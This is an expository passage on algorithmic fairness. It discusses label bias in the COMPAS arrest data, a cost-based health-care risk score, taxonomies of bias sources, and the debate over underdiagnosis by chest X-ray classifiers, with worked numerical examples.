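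ProPublica and its critics measured new arrests rather than reoffending itself, and arrests miss most crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the arrest record has a label bias, and even a score that passes the test of sufficiency may be unfair.

In the worked example for Chouldechova's identity, the recorded prevalences were 50% and 30%, and PPV was 60% in both groups. Suppose that police catch everyone who reoffends in the first group but only three-quarters of those in the second, regardless of their scores. The second group then has 400 true reoffenders instead of the recorded 300, and the model has marked 240 of them as positive. A positive result is therefore correct 80% of the time in the second group and 60% in the first, although PPV calculated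 from arrest records is the same for both.

Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that arrests for minor offences probably overstate the risk for minorities, and recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less skewed. However, heavier policing can also distort the information used to compute a score. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* models two groups with the same prevalence, one of which police watch more closely, so that even its harmless members have more signs of risk on record. In one simulation, the false positive rate was 14.8% in the closely watched group and 1.1% in the other.

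Two recent studies reanalysed ProPublica's data with methods that try to separate these influences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) compared Black defendants with otherwise similar people by weighting or matching them on their recorded characteristics. Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, so the difference presumably comes from other inputs that the comparison did not fully equalise. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also conclude that COMPAS amplifies a bias in its training data, but this is poorly supported, because the file they call the training data is one ProPublica compiled from people COMPAS had already scored, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes.

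Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, instead tested whether Black and white defendants with the same risk rating went equally long without a new arrest. They followed 8,690 people from their release and shuffled the race labels 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance could produce. They found no significant gap among people with medium or high ratings, but only 396 white defendants had a high rating, so the test could have missed a modest gap in that group. Among people with low ratings, police arrested Black defendants sooner and more often. After adjustment for other recorded characteristics, the rate of new arrests was 25% higher for Black defendants, with a 95% range of 9% to 43%. The gap persisted when the researchers compared only people with identical scores.

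This gap became detectable about nine months after release, so a study with a six-month follow-up could have concluded that COMPAS satisfied sufficiency at every risk level. Han and colleagues suggest that the cause may be unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release, though differences in policing may also contribute. If released Black defendants committed more crimes than white defendants with the same low scores, their scores were too low, but if police only caught them more often, the scores may have been accurate or even too high.

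### What a failed criterion can diagnose

In a taxonomy of bias, "unequal false positive rates" therefore describes a pattern without identifying its cause. A higher false positive rate in one group has at least four possible explanations, and the recorded outcomes of people with the same score can be used to rule out some of them.

| Possible explanation | Recorded reoffending at the same score, compared with the other group |
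|---|---|
| The group has a higher prevalence, and the scores are accurate | About the same |
| The model shifts the group's scores upwards | Lower |
| Heavier policing adds to the group's past record but not to its later arrests | Lower |
| Heavier policing adds to both its past record and its later arrests | Lower, the same or higher, depending on the size of each effect |

According to the arrest records, Black defendants reoffended at about the same rate as white defendants with the same COMPAS score, or slightly more often. This is evidence against the second and third explanations as the main cause of the gap. It cannot distinguish the first from the fourth, although the two have very different implications for what a court should do. Distinguishing them would require data on crimes that did not lead to an arrest, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that no reliable data of this kind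 exist.

Passing a criterion is weak evidence too. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the overall rates. Smola and Smola prove a more general result about criteria that compare a quantity's average between two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of such criteria and still fail another, even when prevalence is equal. They count every difference in the data as potentially unfair, including many that nobody would object to, so an evaluator still has to decide which differences matter before choosing what to test.

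## A health-care risk score and the classification of bias by source

The arrest records in the COMPAS dispute were a doubtful measure of crime, but nobody had a better measure to compare them with. Researchers had one when they studied a health-care score that predicted how much patients would cost. A hospital used the score to find the patients who most needed help, and medical records showed how ill those patients were. The comparison revealed label bias, a systematic difference, varying by subgroup, between the recorded label and what it is meant to represent.

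### A cost forecast used to find the sickest patients

Many American health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help decide who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these products at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The study did not name the product or its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, so other hospitals could not tell from it whether they used the same software.

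The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrollment in the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit from it.

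The researchers obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients. For each score, they looked up how ill the patient was in the year the score was meant to predict, measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure. If the score reflected need equally well for both races, Black and white patients with the same score would have been equally ill on average.

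At the 97th percentile of the risk score, the cut-off for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions depends on doctors' diagnoses, so the researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to an estimated 30% difference in death rates.

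Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Why tests against cost looked sound

An evaluator who compared the scores with the developer's label, the following year's costs, would have found little difference in cost between Black and white patients with the same score. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. With cost as the label, the score therefore came close to satisfying sufficiency, the kind of criterion that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

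A test of demographic parity would also have been misleading. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those whom the hospital selected automatically, so comparing selection rates would suggest that the score favoured them. However, Black patients were much sicker. They had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, 58% more than the average of 1.2 for white patients, but their average cost was only 12% higher. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients.

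Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of reason for the gap in spending. Poverty can make it hard to see a doctor even with insurance, because of transport, work or child care. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust. In one trial they cite, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The types of spending also differed, with Black patients having lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

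A more accurate forecast would not have solved the problem. Suppose that each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in a white patient and $1,600 in a Black patient, and that a model predicts these costs perfectly. A program tries to select the patients with four or more conditions by accepting everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. The table describes two invented groups of 100 patients.

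| Conditions | Patients in each group | Cost, white | Accepted | Cost, Black | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | $6,000 | no | $4,800 | no |
| 4 | 30 | $8,000 | yes | $6,400 | no |
| 5 | 30 | $10,000 | yes | $8,000 | yes |

The model has no false positives or false negatives in either group, an AUC of 1 and perfect calibration if the label is "costs at least $8,000". If the label is "has four or more conditions", the true positive rate is 100% for white patients but 50% for Black patients, because the program turns away 30 of the 60 Black patients with that many conditions. Borkan and colleagues' five metrics would also fail to reveal the fault if they were computed with the cost label.

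### What changed with the label

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Each row of the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from one model.

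| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but also had some ability to predict the others. A developer could have defended any of the three labels on grounds of accuracy. Yet the Black share of the selected patients ranged from 14.1% to 26.7%, depending on the label.

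These figures are a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the widely quoted 46.5%. The simulation behind that number used patients' actual illnesses, which no hospital knows in advance. It also replaced white patients only with Black ones, although some white patients below the cut-off were presumably very ill too.

Review by doctors did little to correct the bias, just as human review was a weak safeguard in police face searches. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain (reported p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

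The developer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected because the new index included health, which the test measured. But the sample, inputs and training process stayed the same, so the drop is strong evidence that the label was the source of most of the bias.

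### Seven sources of harm

Classifying bias by source is useful if it helps people choose a repair. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) begins with two imaginary models that perform poorly for women. One detects heart attacks and improves when its developer adds more records of women who had them. The other predicts which job applicants are suitable, using human assessors' ratings as labels. Adding more data on women does not improve this model, because the new ratings are prejudiced too.

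Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm according to the stage of development or use at which each arises.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to a harmful model | A language model links "nurse" with women because the texts it learned from do |
| Representation bias | The training data contain too few cases of some kinds of people | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
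| Measurement bias | A recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real quantity, or its quality differs between groups | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for which the same input means different things | A general text classifier misreads the slang and emojis of young people in Chicago gangs |
| Learning bias | Choices in training widen the gaps in performance | Developers shrink a model, and it loses accuracy mainly on rare kinds of cases |
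| Evaluation bias | The test data do not represent the people on whom the model will be used | Dark-skinned women make up less than 8% of two common sets of test faces |
| Deployment bias | People use a model for a different problem from the one it was built to solve | Judges use a score for the risk of reoffending to set the length of a sentence |

The health-care score's fault fits measurement bias well. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways a proxy can fail: it may oversimplify a complex quantity, or its method of measurement or its accuracy may differ between groups. Cost, the score's proxy for health, reduces health to a single amount and understates the needs of Black patients more than those of white patients.

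This diagnosis also implies that collecting more records with the same kind of label would not help, and the bias was present in the developer's much larger dataset. If the model had learned too little about Black patients, or if one formula for both races had fitted them badly, its cost forecasts would probably have been worse for them. The accuracy of these forecasts in the cost tests is therefore evidence against representation, aggregation and learning bias as the main cause.

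However, historical bias fits the same facts equally well. The insurance claims recorded spending correctly, and spending on Black patients was lower for the same illnesses because of unequal access to care. If the software's task was to forecast spending, there is no measurement error, only an accurate record of an unjust situation, but cost is a bad measurement if the task was to find patients in need. The program had both aims, since health systems hoped it would reduce costs as well as help patients.

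Deployment bias is a third possibility. A developer who sold the software as a cost forecast could argue that the hospital applied it to a different problem. The three classifications describe the same events but lead to different repairs. The developer could change the label, the health system could make care easier to obtain, or the hospital could stop using cost forecasts to judge need. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that their categories can overlap. They also decline to give a checklist of repairs, because a checklist would suggest that general solutions exist.

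### Dividing bias by time or by carrier

Two other classifications have only three categories each. In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum classified biases by whether they arise before the system exists, during its design or during its use. In 2022, NIST classified them by whether they lie in an institution, a calculation or a person's judgement.

| Classification | Category | Meaning | In the health-care case |
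|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Pre-existing | Comes from institutions, practices or attitudes that are older than the system | Black patients had less access to care |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Technical | Comes from technical limits or design decisions | Developers chose cost, which claims data record conveniently |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Emergent | Appears when people use the system, often in circumstances that its designers did not expect | The hospital used a cost forecast to judge need |
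| NIST | Systemic | Institutions operate in ways that disadvantage some groups | Black patients had less access to care |
| NIST | Statistical | Results are systematically distorted | Cost understated Black patients' needs |
| NIST | Human | People make skewed judgements | Developers treated cost as equivalent to need |

Friedman and Nissenbaum's division helps developers decide when to check for bias. They can look for pre-existing bias in the data before training a model, but can find emergent bias only by watching how people use the model. Suresh and Guttag note that pre-existing bias corresponds to their historical bias when it concerns social stereotypes reflected in a dataset. Their measurement, aggregation and learning biases would mostly count as technical bias under the older division. Each needs a different repair, so that division is too coarse to help an engineer choose one.

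NIST's classification of bias by source helps an organisation decide who should take part in a review. According to NIST's announcement, the main message of its document was that people should look beyond the data and software for sources of bias, to the social conditions that shape technology. Schwartz and colleagues, who wrote the document, state that the statistical definition of bias does not cover the full range of risks. A team of only statisticians might have confirmed that the cost forecasts were accurate and stopped there, while a doctor or social scientist could have asked who manages to get treatment.

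The boundaries between NIST's categories are unclear in practice. Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues* quotes the explanation that human bias can involve how people fill in missing information, for instance by drawing conclusions from someone's neighbourhood. The health-care developers used cost to fill in missing information about need. This human judgement turned a systemic inequality into a statistical distortion, so all three categories apply to one fault. The category names also don't indicate which step to change. NIST called its document a first step towards detailed guidance.

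### Whether the outputs reveal the source

Real datasets usually contain several biases at once, and nobody knows how large each one is. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial data with known biases. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann's 2025 doctoral thesis, reprints a 2023 study in which Baumann and four co-authors did this. Their program generates artificial people in two groups and adds biases of a chosen type and strength. They then train a model on the data and observe which repairs work.

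A simplified version of their equations shows why the source can be impossible to identify. Let A be 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Let T be a person's true creditworthiness and M the creditworthiness that a bank's records imply. U stands for everything else that affects T, and e for random error in the records. Then

T = U − hA, and M = T − mA + e,

where h is the size of the historical bias and m the size of the measurement bias. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

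M = U − (h + m)A + e.

The bank observes M but not T, so it can estimate only the sum h + m from its data. A recorded gap of 10 points could mean that women are 10 points less creditworthy because of lower incomes (h = 10, m = 0). It could also mean that women are just as creditworthy as men, but bank clerks allow men more time to repay before recording a late payment (h = 0, m = 10). The bank could not distinguish these cases even with an unlimited number of records.

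The two cases need different repairs. In the study's simulations of the second case, the researchers trained a model on biased repayment records and compared its decisions with true creditworthiness, which they knew because they had generated it. The model's accuracy fell as the measurement bias grew. Adjusting its thresholds to equalise true positive rates or positive predictive values did not make them equal when measured against true creditworthiness, because the adjustment relied on the biased records. An evaluator with only those records would have concluded that the model was accurate and fair. Testing the health-care score against cost is misleading in the same way.

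Two other repairs did work. Enforcing demographic parity makes no use of the label, and withholding gender from the model left it unable to learn the recorded gap. Baumann and co-authors warn that demographic parity worked so well partly because they had shifted every woman's record by the same amount. If the gap in creditworthiness is real, demographic parity also makes the model less accurate, since the bank has to approve more loans that people will not repay. Withholding gender worked because none of the other inputs was related to gender. In the health-care case, the developer had withheld race and the bias remained, probably because past costs and other inputs reflected the same unequal access to care.

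Withholding the group marker can have different effects on data that look the same. In a second set of simulations, a college admitted students based on test scores, which were lower in one group. When the lower scores reflected a real difference in skills caused by past disadvantage, withholding group membership had no effect, because the scores already carried the relevant information. When the test understated the group's skills, a model given each applicant's group could correct for the error, so withholding group membership reduced accuracy and created unfairness by every criterion in the study.

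Choosing between these explanations therefore requires knowledge from outside the dataset. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue that many different causal models could have produced a given dataset, so researchers need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them. The scores and costs alone would not have been enough for Obermeyer and colleagues to identify the label as the source. They could do so because they had the software's inputs, its training target and separate health records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

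The choice also involves a moral judgement. Baumann and co-authors point out that people call a real difference between groups historical bias only if they believe the groups would be equal under fair conditions. Someone who regards the difference as legitimate would see no bias in an accurate record of it. Two evaluators could agree on every number, including h and m, and still disagree about whether the model has historical bias.

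### Testing a suspect label

An evaluator who doubts a label can start by comparing it with other plausible ones, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Their test is to train a model on each label, select equally large groups of high-scoring people and compare the share of each race among them. If the shares differ widely, the choice of label matters and somebody has to justify it. The test does not show which label is right. A count of chronic conditions, for example, omits illnesses that doctors failed to diagnose, and Suresh and Guttag cite evidence that misdiagnosis and underdiagnosis are more common in some groups. If doctors more often miss illness in Black patients, the true gap in health at each score was larger than the study found. Agreement between measures with different weaknesses is more convincing than one measure alone, so the blood tests strengthened the result.

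Another option is to measure need more accurately in a sample of patients. Experts could examine these patients thoroughly and record who needs help, without seeing the score or the original label. The sample has to include people with low scores and negative labels, because these are the people whose need a biased label misses. It also has to be large. Suppose experts find 400 people in need in each group, and the original label had identified 90% of them in one group and 75% in the other. The difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 5 points. If one person in five needs help, finding 400 of them takes about 2,000 examinations per group. The quality of expert judgements can also differ between groups, which is a concern with labels for medical images.

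When no better measurement exists, an evaluator can state how large an error in the label would change the conclusion. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain score have a positive label in each of two groups, and that the evaluator would accept a true difference of up to 5 percentage points. Suppose also that the label has no false positives and identifies every true case in one group, but only a share c of the true cases in the other. The true rates are then 30% and 30%/c, which differ by at most 5 points if c is at least about 86%. The evaluator can publish that threshold, and people who know the field can judge whether the label is likely to meet it.

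Kusner and Loftus recommend this kind of sensitivity test, including simulations of the worst plausible case, for influences that nobody can observe, and it would suit the COMPAS data. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases can be fixed by choosing better labels, without special fairness techniques. That was largely true in their case because the hospital already held detailed health records, but a court has no record of unreported crimes to use as a better label.

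## What causes the performance gaps of chest X-ray classifiers

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the health-care score's bias to its label because the hospital kept separate records of how sick its patients were. Public chest X-ray datasets rarely allow such a check, since most of their labels come from radiologists' reports on the same images. If a model misses disease more often in one group than in another, the cause could lie in the model, the patients or the labels, and researchers have argued since 2021 about how to determine which.

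### Missed disease in three collections of X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on each of three public collections of X-rays and on all three combined.

| Collection | Hospital | Images | Average AUC over all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 371,858 | 0.834 |
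| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 223,648 | 0.805 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.835 |
| Combined | All three | 707,626 | 0.859 |

Each image has a label for each of several diseases and a "no finding" label, meaning that none of them is present. Language-processing software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of images with a recorded disease that the model marks "no finding". They were considering a hospital that uses a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A patient whom the model wrongly marks as healthy would wait longer, but one with the wrong disease label would still see a doctor, who could correct the mistake.

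They also measured the opposite error, overdiagnosis, as the share of "no finding" images that the model marks as diseased. They used one threshold for all patients, chosen to maximise the F1 score (a combination of positive predictive value and true positive rate), and averaged the results of five training runs.

In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with data on race and insurance, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In CheXpert, women and patients aged 20 to 40 had the highest rates, although the supplement to *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the paper by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu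 and colleagues, describes the difference between women and men as slight. In the NIH collection, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. Small samples may explain this, as may the hospital's policy of admitting only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

In most of the results, groups with a higher underdiagnosis rate had a lower overdiagnosis rate, whereas a model that simply performed worse on a group would make more errors of both kinds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models selectively marked underserved patients as healthy. This looks like what earlier sections called a score shift. Newer models show a similar pattern. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on both images and text, and found that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by about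 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### One threshold for patients who differ

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) accepts the measurements but argues that they cannot establish underdiagnosis by the model. One of its objections is to the single threshold. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of white, Asian and Black women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 15% of white, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black women under 40. A model that takes these differences into account will give younger women higher scores for "no finding", so a single threshold will produce different error rates across groups.

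An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In it, 9% of older women and 21% of younger women are healthy. X-rays look clear, ambiguous or abnormal, and disease affects their appearance in the same way at every age. The model gives each woman the correct probability that she is healthy, given her X-ray and age group.

| Appearance of X-ray | Share of healthy women | Share of ill women | Score for "no finding", older | Score for "no finding", younger |
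|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Ambiguous | 30% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Abnormal | 10% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the model marks older women "no finding" only if their X-rays are clear, but marks younger women "no finding" if their X-rays are clear or ambiguous. The underdiagnosis rate is 10% for older women and 30% for younger women, while the overdiagnosis rate is 40% for older women and 10% for younger women. So a perfectly calibrated model can produce the inverse relationship that the 2021 study treated as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. Among the women marked "no finding", 63% of the older ones and 56% of the younger ones are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that this share was lower among younger patients.

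A threshold of 0.4 for younger women would give both groups the same error rates. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that such gaps are correctable because the relationship between image and disease is the same in each group. Differences in prevalence explain the gaps between age groups better than those between racial groups. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, the share with no finding is almost the same for Black and white women, so prevalence alone would produce only a small gap.

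### Test labels with the same bias as the training labels

The other main objection is that doctors may themselves underdiagnose some groups, leaving ill patients with the label "no finding". Because the 2021 study split each collection at random into training and test images, any such error would be equally common in both.

Missed diagnoses in the labels can make a fair model appear biased and hide the bias of an unfair one. Suppose that 50 out of 100 patients in an underserved group are ill, but doctors missed 10 of them. The labels record 40 patients as ill and 60 as healthy, while another group's labels are all correct. A model that reads every X-ray correctly will appear to overdiagnose the underserved group, because the 10 patients whom the doctors missed will count as errors. Its overdiagnosis rate will be 10 out of 60, or 17%, in that group and zero in the other. A model that reproduces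 the doctors' mistakes will appear to make no errors in either group, although it misses a fifth of the underserved patients who are ill.

The fair model in this example does not match the published results, in which underserved groups mostly had lower overdiagnosis rates. A model that had partly learned the doctors' mistakes would fit those results better. If more of a group's images are labeled "no finding", for whatever reason, the model will tend to give that group higher scores for "no finding". A real difference in health can therefore lead to the same pattern of errors as a difference in diagnosis.

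The automatic labels add further errors. When researchers compared them with radiologists' annotations of CheXpert images, the F1 score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76, where 1 is complete agreement. Errors this large matter most for the smallest groups.

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022) was a separate critique in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*, where Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques in 2022. In their original article, they had already acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases, and argued that the models amplified those biases by also missing patients whom doctors had diagnosed correctly. They also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence differs, because a patient who misses treatment is harmed whatever the reason for the error.

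They also had doubts about using a separate threshold for each group. Small groups provide too little data to set a threshold reliably, and the number of thresholds grows quickly when groups combine race, sex and age. Equalising both error rates may also require deliberately making the model worse for some patients. Equalising only the underdiagnosis rate is easy but could create large gaps in overdiagnosis.

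The two sides partly disagree about what the test is for. The underdiagnosis rate is a reasonable measure of harm if the labels are roughly right. Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the models are fair, and they accept that patients may suffer equally whatever causes the gap. But a hospital that wants to repair a model needs to know the cause, because a new threshold can correct for a difference in prevalence but not for inconsistent labels.

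### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Two of the critics, with other researchers, developed their argument into a general classification in *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from the process that produces a medical dataset. A patient has an underlying condition, the condition affects the image, and someone assigns a label. Group membership can make a difference at each of these points.

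| Disparity | What differs between groups | Example of a legitimate difference | Example of an unfair difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the condition is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears to be in patients of different races |
| Presentation | How the condition looks in an image | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
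| Annotation | How people or software label the same condition | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis from a scan | Software extracts labels less accurately from reports in Spanish than from reports in English |

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2024) expresses these differences as probabilities. Let Z be the condition, X its signs in the image, Y the label and A the group. The probability that varies between groups is P(Z | A) in a prevalence disparity, P(X | Z, A) in a presentation disparity and P(Y | Z, A) in an annotation disparity.

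This classification comes closer to identifying a repair than the health-care classifications in the previous section, which mostly identified the stage at which something went wrong. Developers can reduce an unfair prevalence disparity by collecting more cases or giving some of them extra weight. An unfair presentation disparity usually requires better images, and an unfair annotation disparity may require experts to relabel the data under a consistent policy. If the disparity is legitimate, ordinary training is probably appropriate, and hiding the group from the model can do harm. For example, a model that could not use signs of age would be worse at predicting Alzheimer's disease.

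Jones and colleagues suggest deciding whether a difference is legitimate by imagining hospitals using the model in an unbiased setting and asking whether the difference would remain. This cannot be determined from the data alone, because the legitimate and unfair examples in each row of the table have causal structures that observation cannot distinguish.

The paper's title refers to a theorem that no learning method is best for every problem. By analogy, Jones and colleagues argue that every bias metric and every method of reducing bias rests on causal assumptions. A metric that suits one causal explanation of a dataset may be wrong for another that fits the data equally well. Comparing true positive rates is appropriate if the labels are sound and the recorded differences between groups are legitimate. Demographic parity makes more sense if those differences are artefacts that would disappear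 in an unbiased setting. We can measure how often a model disagrees with the recorded labels without a theory of where the labels came from, but we need such a theory to interpret a gap between groups as a bias of the model.

Researchers often name a cause without establishing it. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, sorted the sources of bias reported in its field. Unrepresentative patient data made up 38% of the instances, and problems with labels 19%. According to the review, these figures show how often papers report each source, not how much of the performance gaps each one causes.

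### When a model can tell the groups apart

The harm from biased labels depends partly on whether a model can recognise a patient's group from the image. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict patients' sex, age, race or skin type from medical images, in 11 combinations of dataset and characteristic. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in one set of eye images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. It was above 0.9 for every characteristic tested in chest X-rays.

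They then changed the labels of a random 25% of the ill patients in one group to "healthy". For each combination, they trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them against the original labels. The altered labels caused no significant loss of accuracy when the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, because the model then had to treat the groups alike and the other group's correct labels mostly made up for the errors. When the groups were easier to recognise, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy.

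This makes annotation bias a greater concern for chest X-rays than for many other images. It also supports the objection to the 2021 study's test data, since the researchers could measure the damage only because they had kept an unaltered set of labels.

A popular response is to train the model so that its internal representation of an image contains no information about the patient's group. The 2024 paper on fair representation learning proves that, if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, this method reduces performance whenever it removes information the model would otherwise use. The method can help only if the bias disappears when the model is deployed, which is again an assumption about what causes the bias.

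### Four kinds of shift between groups

Pfohl and colleagues offer a way to test some of these assumptions. They distinguish four basic ways in which two groups' data can differ. In two of them, the inputs influence the outcome, as smoking influences lung disease, while in the other two the outcome influences the inputs, as pneumonia influences an X-ray. The medical examples in the table are invented.

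| Shift | What differs between groups | What is the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of the outcome for given inputs | One group has more smokers, but smoking carries the same risk in both |
| Outcome shift | The chance of the outcome for given inputs | The mix of inputs | Smoking is equally common, but one group also works with asbestos, which the data omit |
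| Label shift | Prevalence | The inputs of people with the same outcome | Pneumonia is more common in one group but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Presentation shift | The inputs of people with the same outcome | Prevalence | Pneumonia is equally common, but one group gets X-rays at a later stage |

Real data may combine several shifts. Label shift corresponds to a prevalence disparity, and presentation shift to a presentation disparity. An annotation disparity has no direct counterpart, because Pfohl and colleagues mainly consider cases where the labels are sound and the data represent the people the model will be used on.

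The best possible predictor gives the true probability of the outcome for each set of inputs, but even it may perform better on some groups than others. Suppose that 5% of patients with a clear X-ray are ill, compared with 70% of patients with a cloudy one. The most accurate rule marks clear X-rays as healthy and cloudy ones as ill, and is wrong for 5% of the clear X-rays and 30% of the cloudy ones. If 80% of one group's X-rays are clear, the rule is 90% accurate for that group. If only 20% of another group's are clear, it is 75% accurate. No model with the same inputs could do better for either group. The gap arises only because the second group has a larger share of hard cases, much as differences in the spread of risk affected error rates in the COMPAS dispute.

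The best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance on every metric in any of the settings that Pfohl and colleagues examine. Under label shift, a model without access to group membership will have equal true and false positive rates across groups, but its accuracy and positive predictive value can differ.

### Comparing a group with a reweighted population

To find out whether a known difference explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare a subgroup with a version of the whole population that has been made to resemble it. For a subgroup a and a control variable V, their statistic is

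T_a = performance on subgroup a − performance on the whole population, reweighted to match a on V.

V can be the inputs, the labels or the scores. Each case in the population gets a weight proportional to P(A = a | V), the probability that a case with that value of V belongs to the subgroup. If T_a is close to zero, the difference in the distribution of V between the subgroup and the population is enough to explain the gap in the metric.

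Suppose a model has a sensitivity (true positive rate) of 0.8 and a specificity (true negative rate) of 0.9 in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. Prevalence is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 200 |
| Healthy patients | 500 | 800 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 50 | 80 |
| True negatives | 450 | 720 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.88 |
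| Positive predictive value | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The model seems better for group B by accuracy but much worse by positive predictive value. To control for the label, an evaluator weights all 2,000 patients to match group B's mix of ill and healthy patients. Of the 700 ill patients, 200 are in group B, so each ill patient gets a weight of 200/700. Of the 1,300 healthy patients, 800 are in group B, so each healthy patient gets a weight of 800/1,300. The reweighted population then has 200 ill and 800 healthy patients, as group B does.

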